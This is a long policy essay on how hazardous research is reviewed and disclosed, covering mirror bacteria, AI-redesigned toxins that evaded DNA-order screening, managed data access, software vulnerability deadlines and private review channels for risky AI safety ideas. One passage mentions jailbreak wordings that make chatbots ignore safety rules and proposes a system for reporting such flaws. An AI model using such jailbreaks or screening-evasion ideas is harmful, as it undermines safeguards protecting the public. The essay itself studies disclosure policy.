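The main molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes one participant, the biologist John Glass, as saying that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

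Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Chemists briefly raised this danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology was distant. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking into it with money from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

In February 2022 Esvelt privately described his worries about mirror cells to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman could not reassure him, and asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not reassure Relman either. By late 2023 this had grown into an organised review, whose organisers asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

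The group then briefed the White House, the NSA, research funders, the United Nations and several governments before going public. In December 2024, 38 biologists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. The New York Times (2024) reported that Kate Adamala and her colleagues had decided to abandon their work towards mirror cells.

The scientists published because they thought staying silent was riskier. Researchers with good intentions were already working towards mirror cells and would have continued without a warning. Making a mirror cell would take many skilled people, a large budget and years of work, so the warning gave little help to anyone who wanted to do harm soon. This reasoning would not apply to a weapon that one person could build in a month.

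One weakness is that the group chose its own reviewers. Open Philanthropy had paid for Esvelt's research and helped bring the experts together, and it is unclear how many of those consulted remained unconvinced. However, some reviewers had a lot to lose, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement from people who had always feared the technology. Adamala had shared a grant for this research, and Glass realised that much of his work over 20 years might have helped make the catastrophe possible.

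Some scientists still think the warning is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond current science and that some of the research could lead to useful medicines. Others point out that immune systems already recognise certain sugars in both mirror forms. Experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules could help show whether a ban is necessary, but a very broad ban would restrict them.

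The warning has still changed policy. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and Ornes reports that major funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. If the sceptics are right, a private group that began with two worried scientists will have caused a large false alarm, though mainly about organisms nobody yet knows how to make.

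### Managed access to the protein-design data

In October 2025, *Science* tried the kind of controlled sharing that the bird flu board had asked for, with a paper from a team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In computer tests, the team found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening missed them.

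Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team kept the problem secret while it worked on a fix with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, much as software researchers do with a security flaw. The team published only after the improved screening was in wide use.

The team still had to decide what to do with its data and code, which someone could use to look for remaining gaps. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could check the work and build on it, and some wanted more held back. The team settled on managed access, which means publishing a result but giving its hazardous details only to approved applicants.

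The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the scheme:

1. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
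4. An approved applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before receiving anything.

The scheme also covers what happens to the data in the long run. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and a trusted successor can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund storage and administration permanently. These are improvements on most secrecy schemes, which leave such matters to whoever is in charge later. But committees often put off reviews that have no deadline, and the arrangement does not seem to set one for reconsidering the restrictions.

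The scheme is also not fully independent of the study. According to Microsoft, one of the researchers, Tessa Alexanian, was a technical lead at IBBIS. This gives IBBIS valuable knowledge of the hazards, but it also means that a critic who wants to check the paper has to apply to an organisation that helped produce it. Allowing appeals to an outside body would address this with little extra work.

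It is too early to say how well the scheme works, because there seems to be no public record of how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long decisions take. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) cites the scheme as an example of managed access in academic publishing, but describes its design without reporting results. Many of the original researchers published a follow-up in July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), but this doesn't show whether outsiders can get the data.

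Approving more users makes a scheme like this more useful but also more likely to leak. At the 1% yearly risk per reader used earlier for nuclear and codebreaking secrets, the chance of a leak within five years is about 40% with ten approved users and 92% with 50. Managed access is therefore better at slowing the spread of a hazard than at keeping it secret permanently. Slowing the spread may be enough here, because the companies improved their screening before the paper appeared.

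IBBIS could reduce the risk by keeping the most sensitive software on its own computers and letting approved users send it requests. Carter and Butchello recommend something similar for biological AI tools, because a developer can monitor requests and cut off a user but cannot take back a downloaded file. They also warn that checks should not shut out legitimate researchers in unusual circumstances. A scientist without a university post might have a good reason to want the data but find it hard to convince a committee.

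### How the four reviews compare

| Case | Who chose the reviewers? | Could the authors refuse? | Could they release part of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium papers, 1940 | Physicists, through the National Research Council | Yes, but American editors had agreed to cooperate | Yes, a limited number of researchers received copies |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | The US government | Yes under US advice, but the journals waited and Dutch law held up one paper | Proposed, but nobody built the system |
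| Mirror life, 2022–24 | The scientists who raised the concern, with a funder's help | Yes, since they ran the review themselves | The group gave private briefings, then published |
| Protein design, 2023–25 | The research team, and IBBIS for access requests | Yes, the team designed the restrictions | Yes, in tiers |

Each way of choosing reviewers had its own bias. The physicists whom Breit's committee consulted worked on fission, so they understood the papers but also got to read their competitors' unpublished results. The bird flu board answered to a government that had paid for the research. The organisers of the mirror-life review were already worried about mirror life. Reviewers chosen by scientists seem to have been better informed than those who did the two-minute checks at the patent office, but a panel would be more convincing if someone without a stake in the answer picked at least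 some of its members.

Authors' freedom to refuse mattered less than it appears, because journals largely controlled publication. An American physicist who ignored Breit in 1940 would have struggled to find an editor willing to print the paper. A physicist today could post it online in an afternoon. A modern panel therefore depends much more on authors' goodwill and has to offer them something in return, such as a recorded date, a quick answer or a way to publish most of the work.

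The possibility of partial release made the clearest difference. It lets useful follow-on research continue under a restriction, so a false alarm does less harm, and it gives a divided panel something to agree on. It suited the bird flu papers but would not have helped with mirror life, where the idea itself was the hazard. The US board asked for a way to do it in 2012. Thirteen years later, a leading journal adopted one, with company funding, for the data from a single study.

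## How does software security limit the time a flaw stays secret?

In coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a software flaw report it privately to whoever can fix it, and usually say from the start when they will publish. None of the scientific panels promised authors that a restriction would end on a set date. Thousands of flaws have gone through coordinated disclosure, so there are unusually good records of how it works.

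### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that several brands of phone use to open photos. She reports it to the small company that makes the software, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The engineers confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a fix, or patch. The company releases the patch, phone makers include it in their next updates, and the researcher publishes the details. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, counts installation as a separate final phase, because a patch does not protect a phone until its owner installs it.

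If the company ignores the researcher, or the flaw affects dozens of companies, she can ask CERT/CC to act as a go-between. She can still publish at any time, so the process depends on her finding it reasonable.

Publishing the details after the fix adds less risk than it may seem to, because attackers can already learn much of the secret by studying what the patch changed. Publication gives defenders the same information, lets them check that the patch works, and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

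### Why researchers set deadlines

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let companies choose when flaws in their products were made public, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that searches widely used software for flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some companies never fixed the flaw. A company had little reason to hurry, because its customers bore most of the risk without knowing it.

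With a deadline, the flaw becomes public on a set day unless the company gives the researcher a good reason to wait. Otherwise it would stay secret until the company got round to fixing it, and the researcher would have to keep asking. The company can also make further secrecy unnecessary by releasing a patch. The US agencies likewise made disclosure the default in 1945, when they agreed to lift nearly all wartime secrecy orders on one day unless an agency asked to keep them.

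Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a company that released a patch in time got another 30 days before publication so that users could install it. A company could also ask for up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. If attackers were already using the flaw, the company had seven days to fix it.

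If a company decides that a report is not a security problem, Project Zero publishes it as an ordinary bug. The company therefore cannot dismiss a report and also insist on secrecy, which gives it a good reason to assess each report carefully.

Project Zero has applied its deadlines strictly and lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that stayed secret for 216 days. By July 2025, companies had met the deadline for fixing 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch.

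Publishing those 95 put some users at risk. Project Zero argued that the risk was small, because each report usually covered only one part of an attack and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument was reasonable when building the rest took rare skill, but AI has since made that work easier.

### How long do fixes take?

Companies took an average of 61 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, according to Schoen (2022). The average was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft, which normally released security updates once a month. The overall average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021.

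Deadlines probably explain some of the improvement, but Project Zero also changed which products it studied. Its reports may also get unusually quick attention because companies know it will publish.

A patch can take longer to reach users than to write. For WebKit, the open-source software behind Apple's Safari browser, a patch appeared in the public code after about 12 days on average, but took another 61 days to reach users. During those two months, an attacker who read the code carefully could have learned about a flaw that most users could do nothing about.

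More recent figures are similar. Project Zero's published list shows that by 3 November 2026 companies had closed 57 of the reports it made that year, in a median of 42 days. This median understates the usual time, because 44 newer reports were still open and six had passed their deadline. Five of those six concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android software, so even Google, which employs the team, has not always met the deadline.

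### Announcing a report early

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the company, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). In the photo example, the phone makers would learn that a patch was coming and could prepare to include it. Before this change, they might have heard about the flaw only when the patch came out.

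Announcing that a secret exists is safest when outsiders already expect secrets of that kind. Everyone assumes that complicated software has flaws, so hearing of one more in a phone's photo software does not help an attacker much. By contrast, when Georgy Flyorov inferred an American bomb project from missing physics papers in 1942, it was still unclear whether an atomic bomb was worth pursuing, so the hint was valuable.

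### Flaws that the US government keeps

Governments also find flaws, and sometimes want to keep them secret, because an unpatched flaw can let an intelligence agency into a foreign computer. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with such flaws. Its 2017 charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Officials also have intermediate options, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

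The review board has ten members (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017): the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, plus the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The board is broader than the group of defence agencies that request secrecy orders, and some of its members have good reason to care about ordinary users. But the NSA, which uses software flaws to spy, runs the board's secretariat.

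The board has to reconsider a decision to withhold a flaw after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017), but it does not have to publish the flaw by any fixed date. The yearly review seems to lead to some disclosures. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years.

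The public appendix does not give the number of flaws the government kept, so the public cannot work out what share the government discloses. According to the appendix, the intelligence agencies do not track how many of the disclosed flaws companies patched. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report.

Critics object that keeping a flaw secret leaves a company's customers exposed to anyone else who finds it. In 2017 someone leaked flaws in Microsoft software that the NSA had kept secret, and attackers used them in WannaCry, malicious software that crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

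Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked the government to disclose flaws through existing channels, such as those at the Department of Homeland Security, and to follow the industry's usual practice. The charter left the board to agree on its own guidelines for disclosure. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process now needs broader changes because AI is about to produce a flood of newly found flaws.

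### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

The number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 629, or about 12%. That share will probably rise, since many of the reports were recent, but volunteers can't read hundreds of reports in a month, even with a deadline.

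Anthropic has a backlog too. Its models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had checked. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings that went through those firms, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. The disclosure period begins when the maintainer gets the report, so a confirmed flaw that the finder hasn't yet reported has no deadline.

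Secrecy is also worth less when other people's AI systems can find the same flaw. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds it, the secret has about an 86% chance of lasting 90 days. If the monthly chance is 40%, the secret has a 60% chance of lasting 30 days and a 22% chance of lasting 90. The true rates are unknown, but Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, quotes a Red Hat engineer who described getting duplicate reports of the same issue.

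Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, had started that discussion in April. Stanley (2026) wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that an AI system had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet address software who seemed to agree. Another participant called publishing the reports careless. That objection is strongest for flaws that take months to fix, because publication would immediately give attackers a flaw they might otherwise have found later.

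In November both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines, which take effect from early 2027.

| | Default time before publication | If attackers already use the flaw | Reasons to wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | A standard or core system component has to change |
| Project Zero, old policy | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | 7 days to fix it | A patch due within 14 days, or a rare exception |
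| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Google's separate policy applies | Rare exceptions, such as Spectre and Meltdown |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | Progress on a patch, or software that is hard to update |

Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes the details on the set day, even if the company hasn't patched the flaw. It therefore no longer has to argue about what counts as fixed. Those arguments had become unmanageable once the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

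Companies persuaded Project Zero to phase in the change. They warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Their concern was reasonable, since 38 of the 57 reports closed in 2026 took longer than 30 days.

Anthropic has had trouble enforcing its own deadline. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit. The company gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension was kind to overworked volunteers, but maintainers may take the next deadline less seriously.

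The US government has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the same. Researchers well outside software could use a hash to prove later that they had an idea first, without showing it to a journal editor or a committee as the uranium physicists did. It would prove only that they had the text by the day the hash was published, not that the idea was good.

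### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI systems also have flaws, such as wordings that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a system for reporting them. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce and sort reports more easily. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test systems in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

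The last proposal matters because the same trick may work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and if that company publishes its fix, it may alert attackers to the flaw. The fix may also be less reliable than a software patch, because a model trained to refuse one harmful request may still comply with a slightly different wording.

### Ideas that have no fix

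A deadline is useful in software because the company can write a patch in that time, so many users are safe when the details come out. A dangerous idea may have no fix, and nobody responsible for finding one. If a biologist worked out how to make a virus more deadly, nobody could develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world within 90 days. Publishing the method on day 90 would help an attacker about as much as publishing it on day one, and everyone else would be no better protected.

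Some dangerous ideas are more like software flaws because they have a remedy. The researchers who used AI to redesign toxins could wait for DNA companies to improve their screening. The weaknesses in cryptography announced in December 2026 can also be fixed, but replacing the affected algorithms everywhere may take years. In such cases, the deadline for disclosure should depend on how long the defence will take and how soon someone else is likely to make the same discovery.

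Even when there is no defence yet, an idea shouldn't stay secret indefinitely, because the people who might invent a defence can't work on a danger they have never heard of. Open-ended secrecy would also repeat the problem with secrecy orders, which agencies renew year after year with little sign of reconsidering them. The deadline would work better if it forced a new decision rather than publication. On the set day, whoever wants more secrecy would have to explain what has changed, who is working on a defence and why the idea still needs protection. Without a convincing answer, they would have to release at least the harmless parts.

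This is harder to enforce than a software deadline. A software company knows that a researcher who is tired of waiting can publish the flaw. But a responsible person will not publish a method for making a deadly virus, even if a committee's decision is late, so the committee has less reason to hurry. An outside body would have to apply the pressure, for example by publishing how many decisions were overdue.

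High-risk AI safety proposals also differ in whether anyone can fix what they reveal. If a proposal reveals a weakness in one company's model, the company can restrict or retrain it, and a deadline gives it a reason to do so quickly. If people have already downloaded the model, the company cannot change their copies. If the proposal is a training method that would make almost any model more capable, there is nobody to report it to and nothing to patch.

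## Where can someone take a risky AI safety idea today?

Someone with a high-risk AI safety proposal can ask friends, use an advice service or write to an AI company. But no public service seems to read the whole idea in confidence and return an expert judgment. Researchers with good connections share private documents among people they trust, but newcomers usually don't have those connections.

Suppose a self-taught researcher finds a change to training that makes a small AI model more honest. The change also makes the model learn much faster, so any AI company could use it to build more capable systems. She doesn't know whether her measurements are right or whether the companies already use the method. She could email a company's safety team, but that company would profit from faster training.

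### MIRI's private research

Some organisations have made rules for risky ideas that come up in their own work. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep its research private by default. It would publish a result only after deciding that it was worth releasing, whereas most research groups publish unless they see a reason not to.

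Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people build powerful AI sooner. He also expected researchers to think more freely if they could pursue a new idea without first asking whether it was safe to share. The main drawback was that donors and other researchers would find MIRI's work harder to judge.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed and would no longer be its main effort. In January 2024 it ranked technical research below policy work and public communication, which have to be public to be of much use.

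MIRI still published some theoretical work during those years but kept most results of the failed programme private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the secrecy stopped anything dangerous from spreading, or whether their criticism would have exposed the problems sooner. They also can't learn much from what MIRI tried.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It covered ideas that could speed up the development of very capable AI, such as a new technique for training networks faster. It even covered the company's interest in techniques that others had already published, because news of that interest might draw attention to them.

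The policy had three levels:

- Only people on a written list could know about a secret project.
- Members of named groups, such as another AI safety organisation, could know about a private project.
- Anyone could know about a public project, though staff still had to use discretion.

Each secret or private project had a document recording who knew about it and what they could tell other people. The company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the coordinator and had access to every project. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior managers.

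Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation similar to the earlier one for leaks. Even if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%.

The policy made secrecy easy to start and hard to end, as the US wartime system did. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. A secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. A private project could become public only if every member agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved.

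Those trusted outsiders were the part of the policy most like a review panel, but Conjecture had not yet recruited them when it published the policy. It was considering several well-known alignment researchers.

Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but it does not seem to have published what it learned. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force, how many projects it covered or whether any secrets leaked. It applied only to employees, interns and collaborators, so the self-taught researcher would have needed a job or a joint project with Conjecture for it to cover her.

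### How Third Opinion works

Third Opinion is the closest existing service to a confidential review channel, and it is open to people outside the organisation that runs it. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced it that December. It is for people at leading AI companies who have seen something worrying at work and want to know whether their concern is justified before acting on it.

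Someone in this position has few good ways to find out. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticise the company, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid calling an outside expert. If they go public, they could lose their job and harm the company over a misunderstanding.

The service is free and works as follows:

1. The employee sends a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The question must not include confidential information or anything that identifies the employee or the company.
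2. The staff help to sharpen the question. They suggest asking about a threshold, such as which terms in a leaving agreement would be unacceptable or illegal.
3. The employee and the staff choose suitable experts together. The staff contact the experts, who have to promise confidentiality before they see the question.
4. The experts reply through the staff, so they never deal with the employee directly. If there is time and everyone agrees, the experts can also read one another's answers and revise their own.
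5. The staff delete the conversation 21 days after the case ends, or earlier if the employee asks.

This design protects the employee well. The experts do not know who asked, and the staff share the question only with people the employee has approved. The ban on confidential information adds protection if a court forces the staff to hand over messages they have not yet deleted. It also lets an employee ask for advice without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

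The same ban makes the service unsuitable for reviewing a hazardous idea in full. The self-taught researcher's method is not an employer's secret, but AIWI (formerly OAISIS) tells people to ask questions "without disclosing sensitive information". She could ask how large a training speedup would make the method too dangerous to publish, and an expert might answer that a tenfold speedup would be worrying. But the expert could not check whether she had measured her speedup correctly, and a self-taught researcher is most likely to need help with that measurement.

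This is Arrow's disclosure paradox again. Third Opinion avoids it by asking experts a general question instead of having them judge the secret itself. That works when the danger depends on a fact the employee already understands, such as whether the company skipped a safety test, but not when the experts have to read the method to know whether it is dangerous.

She would also fall outside the service's scope. Its checklist includes whether the question concerns an organisation that may be acting against the public interest, and a person working alone on a new idea has no such organisation to complain about.

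Third Opinion still seems to be running. OAISIS announced in the summer of 2025 that it was changing its name to AIWI, and its website still offered the service in July 2026. AIWI selects experts for each case, so it does not need a standing panel. There seem to be no public figures on how many questions the service has received or how quickly experts answered, so it is hard to say how well it works.

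Official whistleblowing channels have a similar limitation. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the EU's AI Office launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. An employee can use such a tool to report a company that breaks the EU's AI law, but the researcher's idea doesn't break any law.

### Advice from individuals

Individuals have offered to fill some of the gap. In 2024 a researcher who monitored AI companies' safety practices offered, for at least a month, to advise their employees privately and make introductions for possible whistleblowers. A reader asked for strong evidence that the researcher could keep a secret. The researcher admitted having none a stranger could check, although another reader vouched for the researcher. Someone later asked whether the service was still running, and nobody seems to have replied.

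The reader's question was fair, because a new adviser can't point to secrets they have kept without revealing them. An established organisation has the same problem, but it has more to lose from a leak, and its former users can at least say whether they were satisfied.

Biologists have had a better option. A member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, the funder that backed the mirror-life review, posted an invitation on a public forum for people to get in touch about hazardous information. The first message was to contain no sensitive details. If the details mattered, the team would arrange a phone call or another more secure way to discuss them. An expert could then learn enough to give useful advice without sensitive details going through the contact form.

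A second biosecurity specialist in the same discussion would rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because someone was too nervous to ask. This is sensible, since a few unnecessary calls do far less harm than one dangerous publication. But the offer to answer such questions was for biology and depended on particular people having time. It is unclear whether it still stands.

### Forum proposals

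In 2022 an independent researcher proposed a shared private system for AI safety work too risky to publish. Anyone could submit work, whether or not they belonged to an organisation. Trusted people with access to the submissions would look for connections between projects and advise authors who could not see each other's work.

The proposal was meant for three kinds of user. The first was a lone researcher who had stumbled on a powerful training method, like the one in the example. The second wanted to study a neglected topic without drawing attention to it, and needed to know whether anyone had already done the work. The third worked at a large company that had found something useful for safety but had no commercial reason to publish it.

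The proposer then asked roughly a dozen people in the field what they thought. Several said it might be useful if enough people joined, but it did not solve a problem any of them had. None was keen to be one of the trusted readers. The proposer also came to expect that employees of large organisations would only share things there that they would also publish openly, and concluded that the design would probably go unused.

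A commenter objected that this was the wrong test. Each researcher might manage well enough alone while the field lost useful ideas, because nobody could see what the others were holding back. The commenter preferred a simpler shared workspace that didn't require readers to connect separate projects, and noted that at least three people had independently written posts about the problem.

Both have a point. The people the proposer asked worked in the field, so they were more likely than newcomers to have colleagues they could trust. Their lack of interest is therefore weak evidence about what newcomers need. It is much stronger evidence that reviewers would be hard to recruit, because a review service needs the same well-informed people, and they did not want the job. Any new channel would probably have to pay them.

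Under the proposal, a company might also refuse to work with someone who had read the private material, for fear of later disputes over who owned an idea. A respectable place to send risky research might also encourage people to do more of it. The proposer thought this risk was small, because a private system would appeal most to people who already worried about publishing.

The lack of a channel also does harm. A newcomer in the same discussion wanted feedback to avoid wasting time on useless research directions, but did not know who could safely see the potentially harmful ones. The proposer suggested getting to know people in the field, and admitted dropping several lines of research because they were too risky to discuss. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it is the same kind of loss that Gross found among firms under secrecy orders, even though no order was involved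 here.

In another forum post, someone asked whether the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, had an ethics committee that people could consult privately about AI. The post described an employee who had seen a company build a dangerous algorithm, and a researcher whose promising idea might have harmful side effects. The committee would need no legal authority, only members trusted to keep secrets and not exploit them. Nobody commented on the post, so nobody there named such a committee.

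### Reviews of companies and their models

Confidential review of AI companies is more advanced than confidential review of outsiders' ideas. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would read the private material and publish their conclusions.

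The first big test came three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly between roughly 1.3 and 3 times as fast). AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

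METR reached this conclusion after seeing internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts to the report and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer cuts but thought them worth accepting to get the report. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

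Outsiders can't easily assess Anthropic's reason for the cuts, because information that speeds up other developers could be both dangerous to spread and valuable to keep from competitors. Anthropic was the company under review and also decided which passages to remove, so it could have protected its business in the name of safety, though there is no evidence that it did. An outside referee could reduce the doubt by checking a sample of the cuts.

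The US government's review of AI models is more secretive. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

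Participating companies can read the framework. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected that the public can't judge the tests or see who helped write them, and that the government's evaluations are secret too. Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments.

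A lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which sought records from the administration, has not settled these questions. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for hiding particular tests, because a company could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn what to look for. Hiding which models the framework covers or how a company can appeal is harder to justify. Even the law behind secrecy orders is public, so inventors at least know who decides and what rights they have.

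METR and the government examine companies and their models. The NSA also dealt with companies when it reportedly asked them to pause their cryptography research. The self-taught researcher can't send her method to any of these reviewers. She has no advanced model for METR to evaluate, and the government's framework tests products that are nearly ready for release.

### Controlled disclosure for safety papers

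*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a review that would reach some individual researchers. NeurIPS is one of the largest AI conferences. The proposal concerns papers that argue that an advanced model is safe enough, or that its safeguards are adequate, when the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

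Such evidence might be a set of questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Without the questions, other researchers can't repeat the test. With them, an attacker would have a guide to what is worth asking. The proposal divides the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence? | What can the paper claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
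| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the research team | Background only, so it can't justify releasing a model |

The third tier gives authors a good reason not to exaggerate the danger of their evidence, because those who refuse to show it even to a confidential panel have to weaken their conclusion.

In the controlled tier, a secure host such as a national AI safety institute would hold the material. A panel of five to seven experts would examine it there, without making copies or learning who wrote the paper. They would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim. The conference would choose the host, so authors could not pick the most lenient one.

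Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified to sit on the panel and that many of them have ties to the companies whose claims they would judge. Members would have to withdraw from cases involving recent co-authors or funders. That is a good rule, but in such a small field it could leave too few people to review some papers.

The panel would also need a lot of experts' time. The trial would cover at most five papers per conference, with 40 to 60 hours of work on each. At that rate, 100 submissions would take two or three people a full year. A service for outsiders could dismiss many weak ideas much faster, but the figures give some sense of how long a careful review takes.

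This is still only a proposal, and it would do little for the self-taught researcher. The panel would assess whether hidden evidence supports a claim about a model's safety, but she needs to know whether her method works and what would happen if she published it. She also needs an answer before she finishes a paper and submits it to a conference.

### Which need is unmet?

The table compares what she could send to each of these reviewers, who would read it and what she would get back.

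| Route | What could she send? | Who would read it? | What would come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts | The full idea, if she trusts them | Whoever she knows | Informal advice |
| Third Opinion | A general question, if it concerned an AI organisation | Experts chosen for the case | Anonymous opinions |
| An AI company | A flaw in its model, or an unsolicited idea | Company staff | Perhaps a fix, perhaps nothing |
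| METR | Nothing, since companies arrange the access | METR's evaluators | No judgment of her idea |
| The US framework | Nothing, unless she had a model to test | The government | Unclear |
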